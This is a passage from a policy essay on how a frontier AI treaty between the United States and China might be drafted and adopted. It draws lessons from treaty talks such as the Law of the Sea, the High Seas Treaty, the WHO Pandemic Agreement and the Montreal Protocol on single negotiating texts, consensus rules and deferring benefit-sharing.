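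AI also differs from seabed mining in that the industry already exists. Negotiators can look at actual revenues and data centres instead of guessing what a first mine might earn, which should make it easier to set a payment companies can afford. But companies with profits to lose can lobby harder than the mining consortia of the 1970s, and estimates of what AI will earn in ten years may be no more reliable than the old forecasts for nodules.

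A common model could help with some of this by showing what a fixed fee, a share of profits or an obligation to provide hosted compute would cost a developer under different assumptions about growth. Developers would have to disclose confidential figures to a body that rival governments trusted, whereas MIT's modellers needed no such disclosures because their mine was hypothetical. The model would be much less useful for the safety limits, because governments disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and have no comparable record to estimate it from.

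The biggest weakness of the 1982 Law of the Sea package was that the United States could keep the parts it liked without accepting the rest. An AI package would need rewards that suppliers can withhold, such as chip sales, hosted compute and market access. But these give the other parties little leverage over the United States, which already has most of the compute. They would have to offer it something it can't get alone, most plausibly verified restraint by China.

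## Who drafts the text and how it is adopted

Even if the United States and China wanted to agree to verified limits on each other's frontier AI, someone would have to draft the terms, and the other states would need a rule for accepting them. Both choices affect how benefits are shared, because whoever controls the draft decides which compromise delegates see last, and the adoption rule determines which states can block it.

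### How a single negotiating text works

If every side tables its own draft, delegates spend much of their time defending their wording. Under a single negotiating text, a chair or mediator keeps one draft, which the sides criticise without offering rival versions. The procedure has five steps:

1. The mediator asks each side what it needs and why, without asking it to accept anything.
2. The mediator writes a rough draft that no side has proposed.
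3. Each side explains which of its needs the draft fails to meet, but may not table a counter-draft.
4. The mediator revises the draft and asks for criticism again, as many times as seems useful.
5. When the mediator can improve the draft no further, each side must say yes or no to all of it.

A government concedes little by explaining its objections to someone else's draft, whereas accepting one clause early might weaken its position on the rest. Its explanations also help the mediator identify the government's priorities. The government decides only once, at the end, when it can see what it would get in return for its concessions.

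Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, credits the method to Fisher, the Harvard law professor who co-wrote *Getting to Yes*, though Fisher and his co-author William Ury traced it to their colleague Louis Sohn, who also worked on the Law of the Sea negotiations. Its best-known use was at Camp David, where President Jimmy Carter mediated between Egypt and Israel from 5 to 17 September 1978. His team went through about 23 drafts. Multiple annotated drafts of the two resulting "framework" documents survive, according to the US Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Camp David is weak evidence for what the method can achieve alone, because the United States also promised to help build two airbases in Israel to replace those Israel would give up in Sinai.

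The decision theorist Howard Raiffa explained in 1982 how the revisions can add value. Suppose the first draft of an AI agreement would leave the leading state and its follower each 1 better off than no deal. After learning that the follower cares most about chips and the leader about inspections, the mediator produces a draft worth 3 to each, then one worth 4 to each. Eventually no change can help one side without hurting the other. The mediator could still switch to a draft worth 6 to the leader and 3 to the follower, or the reverse. Both states would have reason to accept any of these drafts, since each is better than no deal, so the mediator's choice of final draft determines how the gains are shared. If the mediator makes only changes that both sides like, a first draft that favours one side will tend to lead to a final draft that favours the same side.

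### The 1975 text and the chairs' discretion

After six weeks of deadlock in Geneva, delegates to the Law of the Sea Conference turned to a single text as an "expedient", Lake writes in *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*. On 18 April 1975 they asked the chairs of the three main committees to write one text each. The conference's president told the chairs to take account of all the formal and informal discussions, according to the note that opens the United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975). The chairs finished within three weeks.

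Their texts bound no government and were only a basis for further talks. But they put the burden of finding support on delegations that wanted to change a clause rather than on those that wanted to keep it.

In June 1977 the conference asked its president and the three chairs to merge the revised texts into one, as the United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10* records. The United States objected strongly to the new seabed chapter, in which Paul Engo of Cameroon, chair of the committee on seabed mining, had departed from a compromise that delegates had worked out under a Norwegian minister, Jens Evensen. The following year the conference required revisions to come out of the negotiations themselves. A chair could introduce a change independently only if the full conference showed "widespread and substantial support" for it.

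### Two compromises on genetic resources

Genetic resources are plants, animals and microbes whose genes or chemistry people can use to make products such as drugs. Brazil, the African states and other countries rich in species wanted foreign companies to share what they earned from this material. The countries where those companies were based wanted easy access and few obligations.

The two sides were still divided over the Nagoya Protocol on 29 October 2010, the last scheduled day of a UN biodiversity conference in Japan. After consulting some of the main delegations in private, the Japanese presidency, led by environment minister Ryu Matsumoto, presented a complete compromise text that day, with no alternative wordings. The conference adopted it that night.

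Under Japan's text, users of genetic resources must share the benefits on terms agreed with the country that provides the resources. The duty covers research on a plant's chemistry as well as its genes, as provider countries wanted. User countries avoided having to check compliance at patent offices, because each government may choose its own checkpoints. African states sought payment for material that foreigners had collected before the protocol, but got only a promise that the parties would later consider a global sharing mechanism.

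Bolivia and Venezuela were among the governments that criticised Japan's text of the protocol but didn't block it. Developing countries, prominently Brazil, had linked the protocol to new biodiversity targets and a funding plan, so a government that blocked the text might have lost those as well.

Rena Lee, a Singaporean diplomat, faced a similar dispute as president of the UN conference on the High Seas Treaty. States disagreed over genetic resources from the high seas, where no country could claim to be the provider. Lee had been revising a draft since 2019. The last negotiating session, in New York, ran more than a day past its deadline. On the night of 4 March 2023 she announced that delegates had reached agreement, and said they would not reopen the substance when they met again to formally adopt the text.

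Money was among the last issues settled. Lee's final text avoids the need to trace which drug came from which sponge, at least at first. Each developed party pays into a special fund half as much as its assessed contribution to the treaty's budget, so a state assessed at $2 million pays the fund another $1 million. Parties must also share samples and data. These duties extend to material collected before the treaty, unless a party opts out of that extension when it joins. The text's principles include both the common heritage of humankind, which developing states wanted, and the freedom of marine scientific research, which the other side wanted.

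The conference adopted the treaty by consensus in June 2023. Russia distanced itself from the decision but did not block it. Under the conference's rules, states could have adopted the treaty by a two-thirds vote once they had exhausted efforts to reach consensus, so a lone government was unlikely to stop it by withholding agreement. But the threat of a vote can't explain the Nagoya result, because the biodiversity convention's parties had never agreed to allow votes on substantive matters.

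### Why the plastics drafts failed

Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, who chaired the plastics treaty talks in Geneva in August 2025, tried to draft a compromise. About 100 countries wanted the treaty to address growth in plastic production, while oil-producing states wanted it to cover waste management. His first draft, issued on 13 August, contained no limits on production. The European Union and many other delegations called it unacceptable, and Gulf states objected to other parts of it. He issued a second draft in the early hours of 15 August, after the talks had run past their deadline. It described current production as unsustainable but still set no limits, and governments would not accept it even as a basis for more talks. The session ended without a treaty, and Vayas resigned in October.

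Japan and Lee could divide a disputed share, for instance by covering plant chemistry but leaving out old collections. Vayas faced a dispute over whether the treaty should cover production at all, which is harder to compromise on. The oil producers were also content with no deal, and governments had disagreed since 2023 about whether the rules let them vote on substance. Three negotiations are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

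The talks have since continued without settling the main question. On 7 February 2026, governments met to choose a new chair. Kuwait, Iran and Russia wanted more time to find a consensus candidate, but after hours of fruitless talks the delegates voted, and Julio Cordano of Chile won in the second round (Millard, 2026, *Chile's climate summit chief to lead plastic pollution treaty talks*). Electing a chair over objections is much easier than adopting a treaty over them, so it seems premature to conclude, as some campaigners did, that the talks no longer need consensus.

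Cordano has returned to the single-text method. In March he planned one informal document that would record progress without introducing new proposals, according to The New Indian Express' *UN Plastics treaty talks regain momentum*. But KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that his current "aid to negotiations" includes a new article on the treaty's scope, with optional wording that would exclude limits on production. Amy Youngman of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said the document "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". Cordano replied that everybody had to be able to accept the treaty in the end. Heads of delegation will discuss the document in the second week of December, and formal negotiations are due to resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

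Chairs who need consensus often risk looking biased in favour of the states most willing to walk away. Those states have the most influence on the draft, even when the chair is only trying to find a text everyone can accept.

### What consensus produced in November 2026

Under consensus, a conference adopts a text when no participating state formally objects. If 193 states each had an independent 99% chance of accepting a draft, all would accept it only about 14% of the time. Governments reach consensus more often than this because they watch each other and few want to be alone in refusing. Requiring unanimity also helped groups in laboratory experiments find deals that benefited everyone, but those groups had only three or four members.

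The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. Its members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states proposed negotiating binding rules. APR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines.

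At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the parties to UN talks on autonomous weapons reached a compromise that gives experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the conference's president as saying that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Disagreements over procedure also stopped the conference from reviewing how well states were following the existing convention, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

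Consensus kept the United States and Russia in the talks, but it let them reduce a treaty mandate to something much weaker. Frustrated states can negotiate in another forum instead. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reports that Brazil, Chile and Mexico raised this possibility after an earlier deadlock over autonomous weapons. In the 1990s, states that wanted to ban landmines negotiated their own treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where the autonomous weapons talks were later held. The landmine treaty now has more than 160 parties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

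The annual UN climate conference, COP31, ended a day after the weapons decision without an overarching political agreement. The Turkish and Australian presidencies had drafted a text called the Antalya Pact. Their early draft called for a faster phase-out of fossil fuels, but they removed this after Saudi Arabia, India and China objected, according to Daily Maverick's *Longest-ever UN climate talks collapse over fossil fuels and funding* (2026). More than 130 countries wanted the text to restate the transition away from fossil fuels that governments had agreed in 2023, Hindustan Times' *No deal* reports. The presidencies offered only a general reference to the 2023 decision. The European Union, Britain, Panama and several island states rejected this, and the conference president declared that there was no consensus.

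At COP31, states that wanted a stronger text used the consensus rule to reject a weakened one. Critics of consensus usually object that it lets a reluctant minority weaken a text. The EU refused to treat agreement as an end in itself, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. The presidencies had produced no version that both groups preferred to leaving without agreement, although delegates adopted less contentious decisions, including one on the Green Climate Fund. Developing countries also got no decision on their request for $120 billion a year to adapt to climate change, a figure the presidencies had already dropped from an earlier draft.

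The consensus rule is difficult to change because, as Australia's climate minister Chris Bowen said, "you also need consensus to change consensus" (National Herald, *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*). An old proposal from Papua New Guinea and Mexico to amend the climate convention's decision rules was on the provisional agenda, but the conference put it on hold on the first day (Goodfellow, 2026, *The COP we need*). On 3 December, the UN's climate secretariat announced reforms that would give it a larger role in advising presidencies but keep the consensus rule (The Straits Times, 2026, *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks*).

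### When a chair overrules an objection

A chair can also decide that consensus exists despite an objection. Patricia Espinosa, Mexico's foreign minister, did this at the Cancún climate conference in December 2010. Bolivia's ambassador, Pablo Solón, rejected the final texts because they contained no binding emission cuts. He argued that consensus meant the absence of any explicit objection. Espinosa replied that consensus "does not mean unanimity" and that it gave no delegation a veto, according to Climate Action. She recorded his objection and declared the texts adopted.

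She had some room to interpret the rule because the climate convention's parties had never agreed on rules of procedure, as Ecolomics International's *Cancun 2010 Analyses* points out. The rest of the conference also supported her, though some did so reluctantly. TWN, a network that advocates for developing countries, reported that many of these countries had concerns but went along because the mood was "all or nothing".

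The Cancún texts drew partly on the Copenhagen Accord, which a small group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, had negotiated a year earlier. Several states left out of the drafting had objected, so the full conference only took note of the accord rather than adopting it. The Hindu's *Mix of optimism, consensus and compromise at Cancun* reported that the Cancún conference put the accord's emission provisions into a UN framework alongside decisions on finance and technology. Delegates therefore accepted in 2010 much of what they had refused in 2009. A more open process probably helped, but so did the added finance and another year of diplomacy.

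Overruling Bolivia was possible partly because the agreement could work without it. Russia retaliated when the Qatari president of the 2012 climate conference overruled it. Together with Belarus and Ukraine, it blocked the agenda of one of the main negotiating bodies for its whole session in June 2013. At COP30 in 2025, Colombia complained that the presidency had adopted a decision without hearing its objection. The president apologised for the lapse but would not reopen the text, according to e-mc2.gr's *‘Empty Deal’ at COP30 as Petrostates Block Progress on Fossil Fuel Phaseout*.

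### Majority votes and small drafting groups

Majority voting prevents any single state from blocking a decision. African governments used it to move talks on international tax rules to the United Nations from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries. In December 2023 the General Assembly voted 111 to 46, with 10 abstentions, to begin work on a tax convention. The dispute is largely about how to divide the right to tax multinational companies' profits among countries. The United States walked out of the formal negotiations as they began in February 2025. EU members had opposed or abstained in the early votes but stayed to influence the text, which is due in 2027.

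States adopted the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and none has joined. Because the majority didn't have to satisfy those states, it could adopt a complete ban. Supporters hope the treaty will stigmatise nuclear weapons over time, but it has not obliged any state to dismantle one.

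A vote can also hide disagreement about what should follow. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, and that officials from 96 countries attended the resulting talks. The resolution did not open treaty negotiations. In October 2026, 163 states backed another resolution, which the Red Cross described as a call to negotiate, but the November meeting, which worked by consensus, still avoided the word "negotiate".

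A small group can instead draft what powerful states will accept and then invite everyone else. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to an 18-nation committee that they co-chaired. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it. States without nuclear weapons then won several additions, including a duty on all parties to pursue disarmament talks in good faith and a conference every five years to review progress. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. France and China did not join until 1992, and India, which considered the treaty discriminatory, never has.

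| Rule | Who can block | What text tends to result | Who tends to stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict consensus | Any participating state | Vague, or silent on the main dispute | Few states, though frustrated ones may start another forum |
| Consensus despite an isolated objection | A powerful state or a sizeable group | A compromise that most can accept | The overruled state, which may also obstruct later work |
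| Majority vote | Enough states to deny the required majority | Close to what the majority wants | States that would bear the main restrictions or costs |
| Small group drafts, others join | Each member of the group | Workable for the group, with some changes for others | States that think the terms lock in their inferior position |

### A forum, a chair and a rule for frontier AI

A General Assembly majority could set up a conference and adopt a frontier AI treaty over American and Chinese objections, but the treaty would not bind either country. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. The treaty would therefore leave most of the relevant hardware unaffected, much as the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear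 Weapons does not bind any of the states that have nuclear weapons.

If Washington and Beijing wrote the treaty alone, they could at least restrict themselves, but other governments would suspect that the limits existed to keep them behind. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* already makes this charge about the two countries' AI dialogue, warning that talks about strategic stability could turn into an effort to make rules for everyone else. It also suggests that competition for markets may stop the two from colluding too closely, and that India could use this rivalry to influence how they define an "incident" or a "capability threshold".

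Negotiators could combine the two approaches by drawing on the NPT and the climate talks, though nobody has tried this for AI. The United States and China would first negotiate the limits on their own developers and how to verify them. They would then present a joint draft to a wider conference, leaving open the chapters on access to AI, benefit sharing and the role of other states. A neutral chair would combine everything into a single negotiating text.

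The two powers would find this harder than their predecessors did in 1967. The NPT mainly restricted other countries' weapons, which suited both the United States and the Soviet Union, while this treaty would first restrict the drafters' own companies. Other states would have less reason to complain of a double standard, but only if the limits actually bound the leaders in AI.

Three forums could host the wider stage, and each has a drawback. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance includes every UN member, but it meets for two days a year, has no new money from the UN's regular budget and was designed not to negotiate. The Group of 20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa and might be a good place to test a draft. But most countries have no seat of their own there, so they would not get the chance to shape the rules, which is what Barbados demanded at the United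 Nations. A special conference created by the General Assembly would meet that demand, but it would probably need American support to be useful, and that support is doubtful given Trump's hostility to global regulation.

A UN conference would also leave out Taiwan, which manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips but is not a UN member. The negotiators would need a separate arrangement for it. One model is a convention on Pacific tuna that lets Taiwan take part as a "fishing entity" without recognising it as a state.

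The chair should come from a country that has no frontier developer and that both powers can tolerate. Possible choices are Singapore, which has experience from the High Seas Treaty, and Kazakhstan, which has signed both the Chinese-led WAICO agreement and the Finnish-Norwegian Call for Control, though either power might object to them. The 1978 Law of the Sea rule would be a sensible safeguard because it would stop the chair from quietly rewriting the limits. It would still allow a last-day compromise like the one Japan produced at Nagoya, if the conference supported it.

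Adopting the text by consensus, with a two-thirds vote as a last resort, as in the High Seas Treaty negotiations, would prevent a single outsider from blocking it. Two extra conditions would make the result more likely to hold. Changes to the limits would need the consent of both the United States and China, since neither would ratify terms that others had imposed on it. Decisions about money or compute would need a majority of the states that have to provide them, as well as two thirds of the conference. The 1994 seabed agreement has similar voting rules.

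These conditions would give the United States and China more power than any other state, and India or Pakistan could fairly call that a duopoly. Other states could protect themselves through their control over the unfinished chapters and by refusing to join. How well this protects them depends on what the two powers need from them. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Congo has cobalt, so each could demand something before accepting the joint draft. A state with no chips, minerals or data-centre sites could vote, but would have little to withhold if the two powers decided to go ahead without it.

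## Adopting the treaty first and settling the shares later

Negotiators who cannot agree on shares can adopt the rest of a treaty and postpone that dispute. They put general duties in the main text and leave the disputed terms to an annex, a protocol or decisions at later meetings of the parties. An annex normally forms part of the treaty, so a state that joins the treaty also accepts the annex. A protocol is a separate instrument, which a party to the main treaty can usually refuse. If the United States and China drafted limits on frontier AI and left benefit sharing to a wider conference, they would be deferring the dispute in this way.

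### How deferral changes bargaining power

If states adopt the treaty before settling the shares, those that want a share accept a principle instead of a definite amount. Those that would have to pay accept the same principle without knowing what it will cost them. In return, both sides get an adopted text sooner.

The side that performs first then risks what economists call hold-up, where the other side takes advantage of a commitment that can't be reversed. Suppose states without frontier developers would accept inspections that are worth 10 a year to the leading states and cost the other states 4. If the two groups settle inspections and payment together, any payment between 4 and 10 leaves both better off, and Nash's rule would set it at 7. If the inspections start first and the other states cannot easily leave, the leaders already receive their 10 and have little reason to pay. The other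 states can foresee this and may refuse to begin. If the leaders pay first, the recipients can keep the money and ask for more before they admit an inspector.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear states took on their duties from 1970, while the nuclear powers promised only talks on disarmament. In 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent instead of extending it for a fixed period. Non-nuclear states gave up one of their main means of pressure by agreeing to this, and many of them still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain.

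Negotiators can prevent hold-up with a rule that no part of the agreement takes effect until states have adopted every part. In the example, the payment would stay between 4 and 10, but the two groups would together lose 6 for each year of delay. The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement has such a rule.

### The Pandemic Agreement and Article 12

Early access to the virus's genetic data helped drug companies develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly. According to Lambert's *Pandemic treaty negotiations are at an impasse* (2026), about 80% of the doses had gone to high-income countries and 1% to low-income ones seven months into the vaccination campaigns. Lower-income countries wanted a guarantee that if they shared a dangerous pathogen, they would get the resulting vaccines and drugs.

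WHO's member states began pandemic treaty talks in 2021 and needed thirteen formal rounds to reach an agreement (Habibi and Phelan, *Building the Ship while Sailing*, 2025). The World Health Assembly, where those states make decisions, adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025 but left the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system to an annex. Eleven countries abstained, some because the annex was unfinished, according to Third World Network (2025).

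The main text of the WHO Pandemic Agreement already contains the best-known share. Under Article 12, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), each participating manufacturer must sign a binding contract with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, the manufacturer must give WHO rapid access "targeting 20%" of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the pathogen. It donates at least 10% of its production and reserves the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would aim to provide 10 million, at least 5 million of them free. WHO would distribute them according to health risk and need.

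But the article leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to the annex, so governments agreed on a percentage before deciding which companies would owe it. They also postponed the details of annual payments and production licences, and of what companies would owe in an emergency short of a pandemic.

Developing countries have reason to worry about such details. The model contract in WHO's existing framework for sharing pandemic influenza viruses suggests that vaccine makers donate at least 10% of production and reserve at least another 10%. Many of the signed contracts instead provide for donating 8% and reserving 2%, according to Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*. Some contracts also excuse a company from its obligations in extraordinary circumstances, which they define to include pandemic influenza.

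The Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, a rule that Morich and colleagues call uncommon in international law. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, and all elements of the PABS system must start at the same time. Governments could have left the system to a later protocol, but under Article 29 a protocol binds only the states that join it, so a country with a large drug industry could have accepted the main treaty and refused to share benefits. Habibi and Phelan attribute the decision to tie the treaty to the annex to distrust caused by unequal access to COVID-19 products.

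The agreement will not bind governments if a pandemic comes before it is in force. In the resolution that adopted the agreement, WHO (2025) only urged them to apply its relevant provisions voluntarily.

### Eighteen months of talks on the annex

The Assembly gave a working group of all interested states until May 2026 to finish the annex. In October 2025 the officials leading the group issued a seven-page draft. It grew to 37 pages as delegations put back language they thought it had left out. By late January 2026, with 12 negotiating days left, they had made some progress on defining which pathogens the system would cover but little on anything else.

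More than 80 countries proposed standard contracts that would tie access to pathogens to enforceable benefits from the start. According to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, the European Union and other industrialised countries objected to imposing full contractual duties on all early research, regardless of who did it or why. They argued that this would slow science and encourage companies to avoid the system.

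The group missed its deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave it another year. The extended mandate expressly covers "legally binding contracts", which makes it harder for industrialised countries to insist on voluntary sharing. States still disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms, leaving WHO to negotiate the rest with each company. The influenza contracts are evidence for the developing countries' case for complete contracts, because individual negotiation reduced the figure from 20% to 10%.

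In July the African Group and the EU each proposed a working system, which Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, describes. Under the African Group's "federated model", pathogen samples and data stay with the country or a regional centre. A user registers once, and a central catalogue sends each request to whoever holds the data. The analysis runs there, and only the results leave. A manufacturer must accept the holder's terms and sign a contract with WHO to donate 10% of its products and supply another 10% at cost. (Article 12 requires only "affordable prices" for the second part.)

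The EU's "hybrid model" starts from the fact that scientists already share genetic sequences on many platforms, some of which require no registration. Physical samples would go through a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO. Legal obligations would depend on the type of user and whether there was an emergency.

Critics of the African proposal, including the EU, say it could slow research. In response, the proposal cites a European genomic network that it says handles queries across 22 countries in 5 to 30 minutes. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network objects that the hybrid model would let people take sequences anonymously and with no duty to share benefits. Buder points out that both models include a laboratory network, binding contracts and permanent identifiers that would show where a sample or sequence came from.

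Delegates at the September meeting worked on the annex's wording. The draft covered listed pathogens and new ones that met certain criteria, but delegates still disagreed about whether the definition should be open ("including") or closed ("comprised of"). Many countries, most of them developed, wanted governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying such a pathogen. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan (2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*) that their side could not accept a duty to share while developed countries opposed access contracts and early benefits.

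When the ninth meeting opened on 2 November, Algeria repeated the African Group's position that access and benefit sharing are "two inseparable pillars on an equal footing", and asked to discuss the federated model. Pakistan and India, each speaking for a WHO region, also wanted equal footing, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). By then, the EU had shown limited acceptance of sharing products in some emergencies short of a pandemic, according to Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty Reveal Signs of Progress*.

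The meeting ended on 13 November without an agreed annex, though the co-chair from Brazil said there had been "significant progress" on both access and benefits. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) does not mention a choice between the two models. Governments plan three more sessions between January and March and still aim to finish before the Assembly in May 2027.

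### Who has gained from the lock

Developing countries have kept their bargaining position because wealthy countries cannot bring a binding duty to share pathogens into force without also settling how benefits are shared. That position may be weaker than it looks. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, which works on access to medicines, argues that a company can often get a pathogen or its sequence elsewhere. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) proposes that governments enforce benefit sharing when they authorise a product for sale, regardless of which sample its maker used.

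The United States, which has left WHO, is getting pathogen data through bilateral agreements instead. By January 2026 it had made 15, which offer developing countries aid and commercial deals in return for samples and outbreak data. Some experts fear that these agreements will make it harder for the countries to share data independently through WHO. A poor country may find immediate health aid more useful than a claim on future vaccines, but each such deal reduces what developing countries as a group can withhold.

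Delay also harms the talks themselves. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who helped lead the original negotiations and became co-chair of the annex talks in November, warned that long negotiations lose the diplomats and health experts who were there at the start. She also thinks a modest agreement is better than none "because after that, we can build on that" (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). Countries that expect to lose their leverage once the treaty is in force have reason to be cautious about accepting a modest agreement and building on it later.

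### The ozone and high seas treaties

In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer without limiting any chemicals. The United States, Canada and several Nordic countries wanted to ban most uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in aerosol cans, which the United States had largely done already. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost it little because its factories had spare capacity. Each side favoured the limit that would mainly burden the other. They agreed only to do research, exchange information and cooperate, and kept negotiating.

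Thirty months later they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which froze consumption of the main CFCs and then required cuts of up to 50% by the end of the century. The convention did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after the protocol was adopted, so its ability to take effect without a protocol cannot explain why the protocol came so quickly. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole helped, and American CFC producers came to support international limits in 1986.

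Keeping the two texts separate still mattered, because a government that disliked the limits could not block the convention over them. To take effect, the protocol needed only 11 ratifications, from states that made up at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986, so a few small states could not stop it but a group of large consumers could. Poorer countries had to wait until 1990 for their part of the bargain, a fund to help them comply.

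The High Seas Treaty deferred a dispute about money more directly. Its developed parties make fixed payments to a special fund until the parties decide how to share the profits from marine genetic resources. The options include payments when a product reaches a certain stage, a percentage of sales, and a periodic fee based on how much a country uses these resources. If the parties cannot reach consensus, three quarters of those voting can decide. A party that needs more time can postpone the new terms for up to four years, but must keep paying the old rate.

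| | Vienna Convention | High Seas Treaty | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred matter | Limits on ozone-depleting chemicals | Long-term payments for genetic resources | Rules for sharing pathogens and most terms for benefits |
| Can the main treaty start without it? | Yes, after 20 ratifications | Yes, after 60 ratifications | No |
| What applies in the meantime | Research and cooperation | A fixed rate of payment | Voluntary measures |
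| Position in December 2026 | Convention and protocol both in force | In force since January 2026, long-term payments undecided | Not yet open for signature |

Of the three treaties, the only one not in force is the one that could not start until its deferred part was settled. Three cases are too few to show that this requirement caused the delay, however, and entry into force is a low standard of success. The UN climate convention, for example, took effect in 1994 without binding emission cuts. The Kyoto Protocol, which contained such cuts for developed countries, took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. The High Seas Treaty has yet to be tested in this way, because its parties still have to agree on the payments due on commercial products.

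### Proposals for a framework convention on AI

A framework convention sets out general duties and creates a process for agreeing on stricter ones. The Council of Europe opened one on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it sets no limit on frontier development and exempts national security. In a 2024 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges, with protocols to follow. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's proposal for one framework with annexes also takes this approach.

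Some drafts of stricter treaties defer benefits without calling it that. The good-faith clause in Miotti and Wasil's compute cap provides for no payment in the meantime, so it resembles the disarmament promise in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more than the fixed payment rate in the High Seas Treaty.

The main objection to a framework convention is that AI may change too much while governments negotiate the part that matters. The Montreal Protocol took effect about three years and nine months after states adopted the Vienna Convention, which was fast for a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly decline in the compute needed for a given AI capability. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 60 over the same period. If a model took 10^25 operations to train when states adopted the framework, an equally capable one would take about 1.6 × 10^23 when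 the first limit took effect, and many more developers could afford to train it.

Supporters can reply that a framework would give governments inspectors, shared data and a place to meet, so they could agree on limits faster after a serious accident. Governments could also negotiate the first protocol before the framework enters into force, as they did for ozone. These are good reasons to have a framework, but the objection still applies to any plan that postpones the limits. Postponing the shares is less dangerous, if states can be persuaded to accept limits before the shares are settled.

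### Three ways to order an AI bargain

No government has tried any of these sequences for frontier AI, so what follows is inference from the cases above.

Governments could begin with a safety agreement among the essential states and add a benefit protocol later. If the agreement bound only the United States and China at first, other states would have conceded nothing and could still refuse inspections, minerals or data-centre sites. The two powers could delay the protocol until they needed this cooperation. Their need would probably grow as falling training costs brought dangerous models within reach of more countries, but they might respond with tighter export controls instead of payments. If the agreement bound every state immediately, those without frontier developers would have little leverage to secure benefits, like the non-nuclear states after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect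 in 1970. Their duties should therefore begin only when they start receiving some of the benefits.

Postponing the decision on shares can't settle the dispute between the two powers, because a ceiling on training affects the gap between them as soon as it takes effect. They would have to agree on that part of the distribution at the start.

If suppliers instead provided benefits before states agreed on limits, recipients could demand more in return for accepting the limits. In the earlier example, states that had already received an unconditional 7 would still lose 4 by accepting inspections, so they could demand a further payment. Suppliers could reduce this risk by offering hosted compute, which they can withdraw. China's WAICO, which promises capacity-building without limits on AI, is closest to this approach.

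On paper, a lock would protect poorer states best, because any group large enough to block the benefit annex could also block the limits. Leading states that feared a catastrophe would then have to take the group's demands seriously. But a leading state that preferred to race would also gain, since it could prolong the argument about benefits while its companies kept training models. It could also offer chips to a few influential states in bilateral deals, as the United States has offered aid in exchange for pathogen data. If the lock lasted two years, as the pandemic talks are due to (May 2025 to May 2027), the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold in that time.

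A payment that starts when the limits take effect, as in the High Seas Treaty, seems a better model. Suppose the leaders pay 5 a year from the day inspections begin, while negotiators work on a permanent share. The other states gain 1 a year and the leaders gain 5, so the leaders would rather prolong the negotiations than agree to pay 7. The treaty could remove this incentive to delay by automatically raising the payment to 7 over two years and keeping it there until the parties agree on something else.

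Negotiators would have to choose that final figure at the start, which brings back part of the dispute they wanted to postpone. But they could agree on one number without first designing a system of compute allocations, access rights and contracts. A fixed maximum would also address one US objection to the seabed package, that a later conference could change the terms.

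## Paying states to join: funds, grace periods and access to technology

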